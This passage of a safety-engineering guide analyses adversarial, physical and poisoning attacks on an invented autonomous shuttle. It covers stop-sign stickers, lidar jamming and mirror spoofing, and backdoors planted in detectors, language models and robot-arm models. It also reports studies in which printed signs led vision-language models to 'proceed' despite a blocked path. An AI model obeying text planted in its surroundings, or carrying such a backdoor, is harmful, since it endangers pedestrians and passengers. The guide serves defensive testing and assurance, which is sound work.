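- **Targeted poisoning**, which changes the answer for a few chosen cases, such as one patient's unusual wheelchair.
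- **Backdoor poisoning**, which changes the answer whenever the trigger appears.
- **Model poisoning**, which alters the network itself instead of its training data.

Backdoor poisoning normally requires access to both the training data and the operating input. On a public road, anyone can reach the operating input by carrying a trigger past the camera. Some poisoning attacks also work with correct labels. The attacker supplies only the pictures and the labellers draw every box properly, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. These "clean-label" backdoors usually require more poisoned pictures.

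Black-box evasion depends on how easily the attacker can test inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with a spare detector could send that many in 17 minutes at one a second. From the roadside, the attacker would learn only whether the shuttle brakes, and staff would probably notice the attempts long before the thousandth.

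Availability attacks prevent a component from doing its job, or from doing it in time. Poisoning that spoils the whole detector usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so it is dangerous mainly where a retrained network goes into service without a full test. An energy-latency attack is harder to detect from accuracy figures because it uses inputs that take longer to process or consume more power. On the hypothetical shuttle, a slower detector would lengthen the stopping distance, as a slow authentication check does. Many neural networks do the same calculation whatever the picture, so the team should check whether theirs does.

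Most privacy attacks reveal something about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's picture. Like a leak of the booking records, this harms privacy but injures nobody. An attack that reveals properties of the whole dataset may be an exception. If it showed that the dataset had hardly any pictures of wheelchairs after dark, an attacker would know where to look for a weakness.

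Copying the model, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, also injures nobody by itself. But the attacker can use the copy to develop adversarial examples in private, and these often work on the original too. Like the theft of a signing key, model extraction belongs in the safety analysis as a step towards a later attack. SASWG says that limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers can make copying harder, but warns that both reduce performance. Neither suits a moving shuttle, because its detector has to process every picture and report people's positions accurately. A limit on queries makes more sense for the manufacturer's test units.

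### Routes to the shuttle's detector

The table applies this to the invented shuttle. The ordinary controls are still necessary, because without them far more people could use most of these routes.

| Route | Access needed | Ordinary control | What it misses | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern or object in the camera's view | A place beside the road | Authenticated camera link | A genuine picture of a doctored scene | Compare the camera with the lidar |
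| Scene staged during recording | Presence on site on the right day | Signed recordings | A faithful recording of the staged scene | Look for objects that recur suspiciously often |
| Wrong labels | A labeller's login | Passwords and access records | Bad work by an authorised labeller | Have someone else label a random sample again |
| Public picture collection | Ability to contribute pictures | Checksum on the download | Poison present before publication | Trace the sources and examine odd examples |
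| Network trained elsewhere | Ability to publish or alter it | Signature and virus scan | A backdoor in the weights | Justify its use and search for triggers |
| Training library | Ability to change outside code | Review of the manufacturer's own code | A change in code that someone else maintains | Compare results from an independent library |
| Update to the vehicles | The signing key, or an insider's approval | Signature check | A harmful network with a valid signature | Run fixed test pictures before the vehicle moves |
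| Trial attacks on a spare unit | One detector and time | Locked stores | Queries that look like normal testing | Record and limit queries on test units |

For the first two routes, an attacker needs access only to a place, not to data, software or equipment. The first is also available every day the shuttle runs, which is a good reason to start with it.

### What SCSC-153B asks for

The SASWG guidance (SCSC-153B) sets out safety objectives for autonomous systems and gives examples of how to meet them. It covers single computations, the architecture around them and the whole platform. Four of its objectives matter most for attacks through data.

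Objective COM1-1 requires developers to acquire and control data appropriately. They need to check outside data for poisoning, because a small number of malicious examples can create a backdoor, and protect stored data from unauthorised changes. Under COM4-1, which covers software, developers should explicitly justify using any network that someone else has trained, because testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

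Under ARC1-4, the system should tolerate adversarial attempts to disrupt a computation. SASWG deliberately reads "adversarial" broadly, to include poisoned data, tampered networks and compromised libraries as well as altered inputs. It leaves the rest of cyber security, such as staff screening, to the normal security process.

ARC3-1 requires that no inappropriate or unauthorised adaptation occur once the component is in service. "Unauthorised" covers changes made by a malicious outsider, a rogue employee, or a developer who releases a new network before it has passed its checks. But SASWG reasons that the word doesn't apply to components that keep learning in service, because learning is part of their normal use. An attacker who influences the data such a component receives can therefore change the component without any unauthorised act. A check suggested in COM1-1, that new data resembles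 earlier data, partly addresses this. However, the check lets the accepted range widen gradually, and a patient attacker might widen it on purpose.

How much of this a project has to do depends on criticality, meaning how much harm the component could cause. SASWG illustrates the range with a sample for the computation objectives. "Basic" is a likely minimum for components of very low criticality, such as one that a highly dependable subsystem monitors. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. These activities show the difference:

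| Activity | Basic | Very High |
|---|---|---|
| Document how the data was acquired | Yes | Yes |
| Protect stored data from unintentional changes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect stored data from unauthorised changes | No | Yes |
| Check outside data for poisoning | No | Yes |
| Add training data to protect against adversarial examples | No | Yes |
| Verify over the normal range of operating inputs | Yes | Yes |
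| Verify over adversarial inputs | No | Yes |
| Meet the aviation software standard DO-178C or similar | Level D | Level A, the strictest |

None of the Basic activities for data and testing specifically addresses attackers. This omission is reasonable only if the monitoring subsystem would keep working under attack. The hypothetical shuttle's team might claim the Basic level because a separate lidar brake stops for anyone the detector misses, but that claim is not justified if one malicious update can disable both the detector and the brake. The team should also consider who can reach the data, since a detector on a public road is more exposed than the same detector in a locked warehouse.

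SASWG is less confident in the sample than in the objectives, and says the objectives are based more on theory than on practice. A team starting now should check the wording in a later edition, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

### Whether this is only poor robustness

A safety engineer might object that an adversarial example is just another unusual input. On this view, a detector that handles mud, glare and strange clothing well needs no separate analysis of attacks, and the effort would be better spent making it more robust.

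Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, changes that a robustness test might well include, and had used none of the elaborate mathematics common in the research literature. People trying to fool an identity-checking service used masks, and one man used wigs. Without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish even backdoors from features that occur naturally in the data.

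Checks for unfamiliar data can miss adversarial examples, which SASWG describes as inputs very close to a training example, yet confidently misclassified. The simplest such check records the lowest and highest value of each feature in training and accepts any input whose values fall within those ranges. It would reject many pictures taken in thick fog but could easily accept an adversarial example.

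Better average robustness may not stop an attacker either. If the invented detector's miss rate fell from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, accidents would become rarer, but an attacker needs only one pattern that still works. Unlike bad weather, an attacker can also adapt to the defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak ones.

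The objection applies least to poisoning. A backdoor's trigger can be as common as a pair of sunglasses, and the detector responds to it as it was trained to. Adding foggy or muddy pictures to the training set would leave the backdoor in place, but controlling who can supply and change the data might have prevented it.

It makes sense to share the tests but keep the analyses separate. SASWG similarly sets separate objectives for inputs outside the training range, inputs from failed equipment and inputs from an adversary. For the invented shuttle, pictures of people half hidden behind umbrellas can test for both accidental and deliberate obstruction, but the hazard log should have an entry for each. The team can estimate how often umbrellas hide people by counting cases on wet days, but for a deliberate attack it has to ask what access and knowledge someone would need.

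## Testing and protecting the data a learned component receives in operation

To hide a person from the hypothetical shuttle's detector, an attacker has to find a change to the scene that makes the detector miss that person. Such changes exist because a neural network adds up a very large number of small contributions, and an attacker who knows whether each one raises or lowers the output can shift many of them in the same direction.

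### How a small change flips an answer

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Scale them to run from 0 to 1. Now imagine a much simplified detector that multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results, and reports a person when the total is above zero. One pedestrian scores 0.7. If every value moves by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, and each moves in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by

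150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5,

and the detector no longer reports the pedestrian. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by only 0.004. A detector can therefore pass a great many tests with noisy pictures and still be easy to fool. A local change works too. Altering 1% of the values by 0.5 each, as a sticker might, lowers the total by 0.75.

Real networks have many layers, but for small changes around one picture they behave roughly like such a sum. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, write the attacker's problem as

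minimise H(x + δ, x) subject to f(x + δ) = y*.

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change, f is the network and y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. H measures how different the two pictures are. In words, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen wrong answer. To make the search practical, Eykholt and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty:

minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*),

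where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, J measures how far the network's answer is from the wanted one, and λ sets how heavily size counts. A change to a real object has to keep working as the camera approaches. They therefore average J over many distances, angles and kinds of light, and confine δ to the object's surface.

The formula is also useful to defenders, because a test report should specify the same quantities: how large a change the testers allowed, which viewing conditions they used, which wrong answer they tried to produce, and how much they knew about f.

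### From a stop sign to cars on sale

In the best-known demonstration, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every picture taken from fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). It labelled an unaltered stop sign correctly every time.

No vehicle reacted to the sign in these tests. The camera was a smartphone, and the classifier was a research network that the team had built and could inspect in full. The team also cropped each frame to the sign by hand before classifying it. When a program did the cropping less precisely, the average rate of "Speed Limit 45" classifications fell to 70%, although 90% of all classifications were still wrong.

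A car must find a sign before it can classify it, and the network that does this is called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied to Eykholt and colleagues that their altered signs did not fool standard detectors, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) repeats this finding in its history of the field. Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. This work could not show whether such attacks were a general problem for commercial cars, because each team that tested one tested only one.

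Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security symposium, tested four cars from a published list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised both, so the four cars had five functions to attack.

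The team concentrated on hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from recognising a genuine sign. They reproduced three published methods, including the stop-sign method as adapted for detectors, and developed each attack on two research networks. They then printed the patterns and tried them on the cars, whose software they could not inspect. They tested 30 combinations of method, research network and car function, driving each three times. They drove towards the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

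The attack succeeded on all three drives in two of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for moving an attack from one research network to another. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and neither method worked on that car's speed limit function. The earlier figures also did not predict which method would work. The adapted stop-sign method, with a reported rate of only 18.9%, worked reliably on one car, while the method with a reported rate of 89.8% worked on none.

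### Why the research results carried over poorly

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign's type and position, and they cleared that record only after passing the spot.

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car register a sign that doesn't exist, has to work only once. Suppose an approach contains m such moments and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. Over the whole approach, the chances are

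hiding: xᵐ, and appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%. An ordinary test that averages over frames would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

Wang and colleagues applied a refined version of this calculation to measurements on research networks. In the two right-hand columns of the table, the attacker had full access to the network.

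| Hiding method | Success reported between research networks | Combinations that fooled a car | Frames with the sign hidden | Whole approaches with the sign hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted stop-sign method (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Second method (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Third method (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory cannot be the whole explanation. All six attacks failed on the one car that recognised stop signs without a memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had one. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor, and they could not inspect the cars' internals to find others. The networks in the cars may differ too much from the research networks for the attacks to work.

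The low figure also needs some care. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it many more chances to detect and store the sign than the roughly four seconds it would have at 30 mph. Three drives are also few, since an attack that works half the time would fail on all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. The study is good evidence that a success rate on a research network is a poor guide to how a particular car will perform. It is not evidence that cars are safe from such attacks, since one popular model failed every time.

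For the invented shuttle, the calculation about appearing attacks is more worrying, because a false obstacle at the ambulance entrance would stop the shuttle where it must not stop. Wang and colleagues did not try these attacks on the cars. On research networks, the 2019 method made a false stop sign register in 64.2% of approaches even without access to the network, compared with 12.4% for hiding a real one.

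### Attacks on the lidar

The shuttle's lidar cannot distinguish an attacker's laser pulses from its own reflected pulses if both have the same wavelength. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes one of the most effective attacks, which sends pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar does. Nearly every measurement then picks up false returns, and the point cloud (the set of measured positions) becomes close to random noise. Earlier research cited in the paper found that no existing countermeasure was enough to prevent serious consequences such as failing to detect pedestrians. No check on the points alone can pick out the genuine ones. But a whole scan of random points should look unlike any street, so the shuttle may at least be able to detect that its lidar data is unusable.

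An attacker can also falsify the vehicle's position rather than the objects around it. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each lidar scan against previous scans or a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on this matching that works even in cities and indoors, where the many walls and corners often defeated conventional spoofing. The shuttle's team therefore could not rely on the hospital site's many walls and corners for protection.

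Some attacks on lidar need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the sensor's laser beams, which can add or remove objects in the point cloud. The mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, and triggered hazardous driving. Further tests of different arrangements took place in a simulator.

Whether a corrupted scan leads to a collision depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces each attack from sensor to consequence. When spoofing removes an object from the lidar data, the vehicle misses the object only if its sensor fusion relies mainly on lidar. For a collision to follow, the attack must also be nearly continuous and take effect at close range, among other conditions. A team can use these conditions to decide what to measure, because preventing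 any one of them prevents that particular accident.

### Written signs as instructions

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text and replies in text. Developers are trying these models in vehicles and drones because they can cope with situations that the training data barely covers. The models can also read text in the scene, which may affect their output just as an operator's instruction would.

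Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with GPT-4o and InternVL, two models they used without special training for driving. They assumed an attacker who could query the model beforehand and knew its task and standing instructions, but couldn't inspect its weights or touch the vehicle. In a test with a small robotic vehicle, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the right answer was to stop. Printed signs telling it to go on changed the answer:

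| Share of wrong "proceed" answers | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| Sign on the blocking vehicle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Sign beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could crash if it moved forward, but still concluded that the sign suggested it was safe to proceed. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone always chose a clear roof over one with debris. When a sign labelled the roof with debris as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of flights. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in a driving example, so passers-by may not understand what a sign is for.

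GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the rates for newer models may well differ. The wording and appearance of the signs also mattered, and some plain signs had no effect. But the attacker may need less access than Burbano and colleagues assumed. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that text placed in models' surroundings misled them, even though the attacker neither queried the target model nor knew what its user had asked.

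Burbano and colleagues reject making the model ignore all writing as a defence, because vehicles sometimes need to follow an unexpected sign, such as one held up by a road worker. They also doubt that a vehicle could authenticate the person holding a sign on a public street. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives examples of a driving model wrongly following one sign and wrongly ignoring another. When asked to drive ahead, the model instead followed a billboard's instruction to turn right. When asked to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign, it kept going. Ignoring all text would have prevented the wrong turn, but it would also have made it impossible for the model to obey the "Road Closed" sign.

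The invented shuttle's detector only draws boxes around people, so it cannot follow written instructions. If the manufacturer added a vision-language model for unusual situations, signs should be treated like unverified messages, which may make the shuttle more cautious but never less. A "Road Closed" sign could stop the shuttle, but a "Proceed" sign could not override an obstacle in the lidar data. Someone could still stop the shuttle with a home-made sign, but they could do that just as easily by standing in the road.

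### A test that starts from a hazard

A test of the hypothetical shuttle might start from the hazard that it moves towards a person it has not detected. The team would test whether the shuttle, travelling at 5 m/s, stops before reaching a person whose clothing or surroundings someone has altered. The team has to limit the alteration, for example to a printed pattern no larger than a coat, and list the distances, angles and lighting conditions to cover.

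It also has to state the attacker's assumed access, because results under different assumptions are not comparable:

| Assumed access | Who might have it | What the testers may use |
|---|---|---|
| A place beside the road | Any visitor | Patterns developed on public research networks |
| A spare detector | A buyer of a used shuttle | The detector's answers to pictures they choose |
| The weights | A former employee, or the recipient of a leak | Everything inside the network |

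Testing with full access takes less effort than it might seem, because the manufacturer already has the weights. If the shuttle withstands attacks made with full access, attackers with less access who use the same kinds of pattern are less of a concern. If it fails, the team still has to find out whether someone at the roadside could have produced the same result. Testers of a protected shuttle should know how the protection works and try to get round it.

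A component test on recorded pictures comes first, because it can cover thousands of views in a day. Eykholt and colleagues count an altered picture as a successful attack only if the network gave the right answer for the unaltered object from the same position. This matters because in the robotic vehicle test, InternVL gave the wrong answer 17.4% of the time with no sign present, so attributing all of the 42.1% to the sign would overstate its effect.

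The team should keep the results separate by distance. Suppose the invented detector processes ten pictures a second and normally finds a pedestrian at 20 metres. It must do so before 5.7 metres, the shuttle's emergency stopping distance, which leaves 2.9 seconds or about 28 pictures. If a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of pictures and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 28 is

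0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05.

But if the few successful detections all come in the last 5.7 metres, the shuttle hits the wearer every time, even though the average over the approach is 90% in both cases.

The whole-vehicle test then shows how the tracking, lidar and brakes respond to those errors. It needs a closed site and a dummy in place of a person, and the patterns must be kept out of sight of public roads, a precaution that Wang and colleagues took. The testers should alternate runs with and without the pattern, and record whether the shuttle stopped and how far from the dummy. Even 30 runs without a collision would leave some doubt, since an attack that works one time in ten has a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. Someone might also develop a more effective pattern after the test.

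At the ambulance entrance, the testers follow the same procedure but instead try to make the shuttle stop for something that doesn't exist, using pictures, mirrors or false lidar returns. They should measure how long the entrance stays blocked, because a two-second stop is a very different hazard from one that needs a technician.

### A second sensor and a longer memory

Comparing the camera with the lidar makes hiding a person harder if the shuttle brakes when either one detects somebody, because the attacker has to defeat both sensors at once. But a false object in either sensor is then enough to stop the shuttle, which makes appearing attacks easier and adds to the false stops that injure standing passengers. If the shuttle braked only when both sensors agreed, an attacker could hide a person by defeating either sensor, but would have to fool both to cause a false stop. Braking on either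 detection is the better choice for a vehicle among pedestrians, and the team can limit the disruption from false stops. If only one sensor reports an obstacle after the shuttle has stopped, the remote operator could check the camera view and let the shuttle creep past at 1 m/s, with the emergency stop still active.

Using two sensors helps only against attacks that cannot affect both. A laser aimed at the lidar may leave the camera's picture intact, but a mirror reflects both visible light and laser pulses, so it might mislead both sensors. The fusion program can also undo the benefit if it gives the lidar most of the weight. The team should therefore attack one sensor at a time in the whole-vehicle test and check that the other still stops the shuttle.

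For position, the independent source can be an inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation without using outside light. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that uses only inertial signals. They report that it accurately detected lidar spoofing, including their own attack, and reduced the resulting position error. Inertial estimates drift over time, so they are better for detecting a sudden jump in position than for steering across a whole site.

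Keeping detections in memory is a form of consistency over time, and it has to work differently for pedestrians than for signs. A stop sign doesn't move, so the cars that Wang and colleagues tested could safely keep one in memory for a minute. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s may be 3 metres away after two seconds. If the shuttle stores pedestrian detections for two seconds, it has to stay out of a circle with a 3-metre radius around each person's last known position. On a crowded forecourt, these circles would soon overlap and the shuttle would be unable to move. A false detection lasting a tenth of a second would also hold the shuttle for two seconds, and an attacker could repeat this indefinitely.

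The opposite form of consistency is to wait for several detections before reacting. Requiring detections in three pictures in a row delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or 1 metre at full speed, and lets an attacker prevent the reaction by spoiling one picture in every three. It seems reasonable to wait for traffic signs, where a metre matters little, and to brake for a possible pedestrian at the first detection. Neither method helps if the detector never finds the person.

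### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training tries to fix the network itself. Where ordinary training reduces the average error on the training pictures, adversarial training reduces the average of the worst errors that an attacker could cause with a change of limited size:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the error on one picture xᵢ with correct answer yᵢ, n is the number of pictures, and ε is the largest change considered. In practice, the program attacks each picture during training and adjusts the weights to resist that attack. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

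In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on a real robot that follows a person around. One network recognised the hand gestures that switch following on and off. It misread two gestures across seven test scenarios after ordinary training, and also after training against changes of one step on the 256-step colour scale. After training against changes of two steps, which people still cannot notice, it misread 18.

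The second network turned lidar scans into movements. Here they used a stricter relative of adversarial training that guarantees the robot will never choose to drive forward when an object is within 20 centimetres ahead. It came in three levels, with stricter levels covering more kinds of scan:

| Training | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 of 7 |
| Guarantee, level 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Guarantee, level 2 | 4 of 7 |
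| Guarantee, level 3 | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network drove best, but an altered scan could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away. The guaranteed networks were immune to that attack but failed at everyday tasks such as driving down a narrow hallway. At the first two levels, all their failures happened while driving forward, close to the boundary of the situations that the guarantee covered. The gesture network's extra errors were scattered across the scenarios. A team that adopts either method therefore has to repeat its ordinary safety tests, because the new errors may appear where the old network had none.

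That result came from one robot in seven scenarios, and the gesture training adjusted only the last few layers of the network. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) returned to the question with 456 models, using larger networks, newer designs and improved training methods. In simulated driving, most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. None of the networks trained against the largest changes drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving markedly worse in autumn, a season missing from the training data. A safety team would worry about this more than about a small loss of average accuracy, because vehicles on real roads keep meeting conditions that nobody recorded.

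Gesture recognition gave the most promising result. The largest vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a series of patches, reached 88.9% accuracy on new pictures after the improved adversarial training, and 89.7% on validation pictures under attack. The most accurate ordinary network scored 94.1% on new pictures but only 0.8% under attack. Lechner and colleagues still conclude that, over the three tasks, the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the improvements from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. They expect that combining several of these methods may eventually close the gap. The large transformer's results make that plausible for gesture recognition, though no network with a formal guarantee reached the 80% accuracy that the lidar robot needed.

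Suppose the invented shuttle fleet meets a million pedestrians a year, and adversarial training raises the detector's miss rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The detector would then miss 200 people a year instead of 100. The training is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from attacks than the extra misses cause. The team might still use it if the lidar catches nearly all of the extra misses, but would have to show this through testing.

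These methods also train against small changes spread over the picture. The largest change in the 2022 study was eight colour steps, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sticker changes fewer values but changes them much more, so resistance to small, spread-out changes is weak evidence of resistance to stickers.

### What a certified radius covers

Certified robustness replaces trial attacks with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the network's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the best-known proof for large pictures. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) writes the result as the answer c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c), where f is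 the network and x is the picture.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most frequent answer and pB that of the runner-up. No change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

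R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A sticker that alters 1% of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 0.5 each has size

√1,505 × 0.5 ≈ 19.4,

nearly 17 times the radius. At 0.5 each, the certificate covers changes to only five values, fewer than two pixels' worth. Spread over the whole picture, it covers a change of 0.003 per value, less than one colour step. Reaching 19.4 with the same probabilities would take noise with a standard deviation of 8.3, on values that run from 0 to 1, and no network could recognise a pedestrian in that.

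The proof covers only changes within the radius, so a sticker outside it may or may not fool the network. Each certificate also applies to only one image, so certificates for a test set don't guarantee anything about the next camera frame. To certify new frames, the shuttle would have to repeat the sampling as it drove. If one pass took 10 milliseconds and the method needed to process 1,000 copies one after another, the shuttle would travel 50 metres before it had an answer. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because the method estimates pA and pB from samples.

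Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49% of the pictures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual noise protects equally in every direction, which suits few physical attacks, and that researchers have extended the method to other shapes. It also lists several negative results.

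A certificate of this size could support a claim about slight sensor noise or small image compression errors. If the hypothetical shuttle's supplier offers one as protection against attacks, the team should ask for the size of the smallest sticker that defeats the detector, in the same units, and compare the two numbers.

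## Checking training data and acquired models for tampering

An input attack has to exploit a weakness the detector already has. Someone who can influence training, whether at the manufacturer, the labelling contractor or an outside supplier, can create a new weakness and choose what triggers it.

### How a trigger gets into a detector

Suppose an attacker wants the hypothetical shuttle's detector to miss anyone carrying a bag with a particular logo. They add pictures of people with the bag to the training set without drawing boxes around those people. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce the labels, and the easiest way to do that here is to treat the logo as a sign that nobody is there.

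A simplified detector like the earlier one, which reports a person when the score is above zero, shows what happens to the weights. A typical pedestrian again scores 0.7. One further input, t, is 1 when the logo is in view and 0 otherwise. Its weight, w, starts at zero:

score = 0.7 + w × t.

Training on an altered picture lowers w, because the picture is labeled "nobody" and t is 1. If each altered picture lowers w by 0.01, then after 71 of them w is −0.71. Everybody else still scores 0.7, but a person with the bag now scores −0.01, and the detector doesn't report them.

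The altered pictures also lower the weights that recognise people in general, but the ordinary pictures raise those again. The ordinary pictures don't raise w, because t is 0 in all of them. In this simple model, training on a million ordinary pictures instead of ten thousand therefore makes no difference to w.

An accuracy test also misses the backdoor because none of its pictures show the logo, and without the logo the backdoored detector gives the same answers as a clean one. A test ten times as large would miss it too, unless some of the pictures happened to show the logo.

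An attacker who runs the whole training process can aim for both results directly:

minimise over θ: Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ L(f(xᵢ with trigger), y*).

As before, θ is the weights, f the network and L the error on one picture. The first sum covers ordinary pictures xᵢ with their correct answers yᵢ. The second covers pictures with the trigger added, using the attacker's answer y* in place of the correct one. λ sets how much the second sum counts. The first sum is more or less the customer's acceptance test, so the attacker trains the network to pass it.

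*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this risk when many developers were already outsourcing training to cloud services or adapting other people's networks. Gu and colleagues began with a handwritten-digit classifier, then moved to a more realistic example. Their malicious networks performed as well as the best available on the user's training and validation samples, but behaved badly on inputs the attacker chose.

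### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that a poisoner controls a fixed percentage of the training data. That assumption makes large models look safe, because most attackers could not insert even 0.1% of an enormous dataset. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

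Researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents through each dataset and repeated every combination three times with different random numbers, for a total of 72 models.

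Each altered document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 altered documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

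The number of altered items also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success against one model with 8 billion weights. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first round of training survive the later rounds that turn a raw model into a product, and they tried only a few simple behaviours.

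The figure of 250 does not transfer directly to the shuttle. The language models' trigger was an exact phrase, whereas a logo on a bag changes size, angle and brightness as its owner walks, so a detector might need more examples to learn it. Gibberish is also easier to teach than a well-timed swerve. An attacker would probably find it harder to insert pictures into the shuttle's training data than text into a language model's, because most of the pictures come from the manufacturer's own vehicles, while anyone can publish text on the web. However, many robots learn from so few recordings that 250 altered ones would outnumber the genuine ones. It is useful for a safety team to estimate how many items an attacker could insert, because a low percentage offers little reassurance.

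### Two or three bad demonstrations

Some newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers typically adapt such a model to a task with a few hundred recorded demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones for a real robot arm that picks up and places objects. When the instruction contained the trigger word, the arm froze in one position and never completed the task. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, regardless of how many poisoned demonstrations the training data contained. A single poisoned demonstration cut success with the trigger to 6.7%. Bühler and Schutera warn that open-source robotics relies on trust in community contributions.

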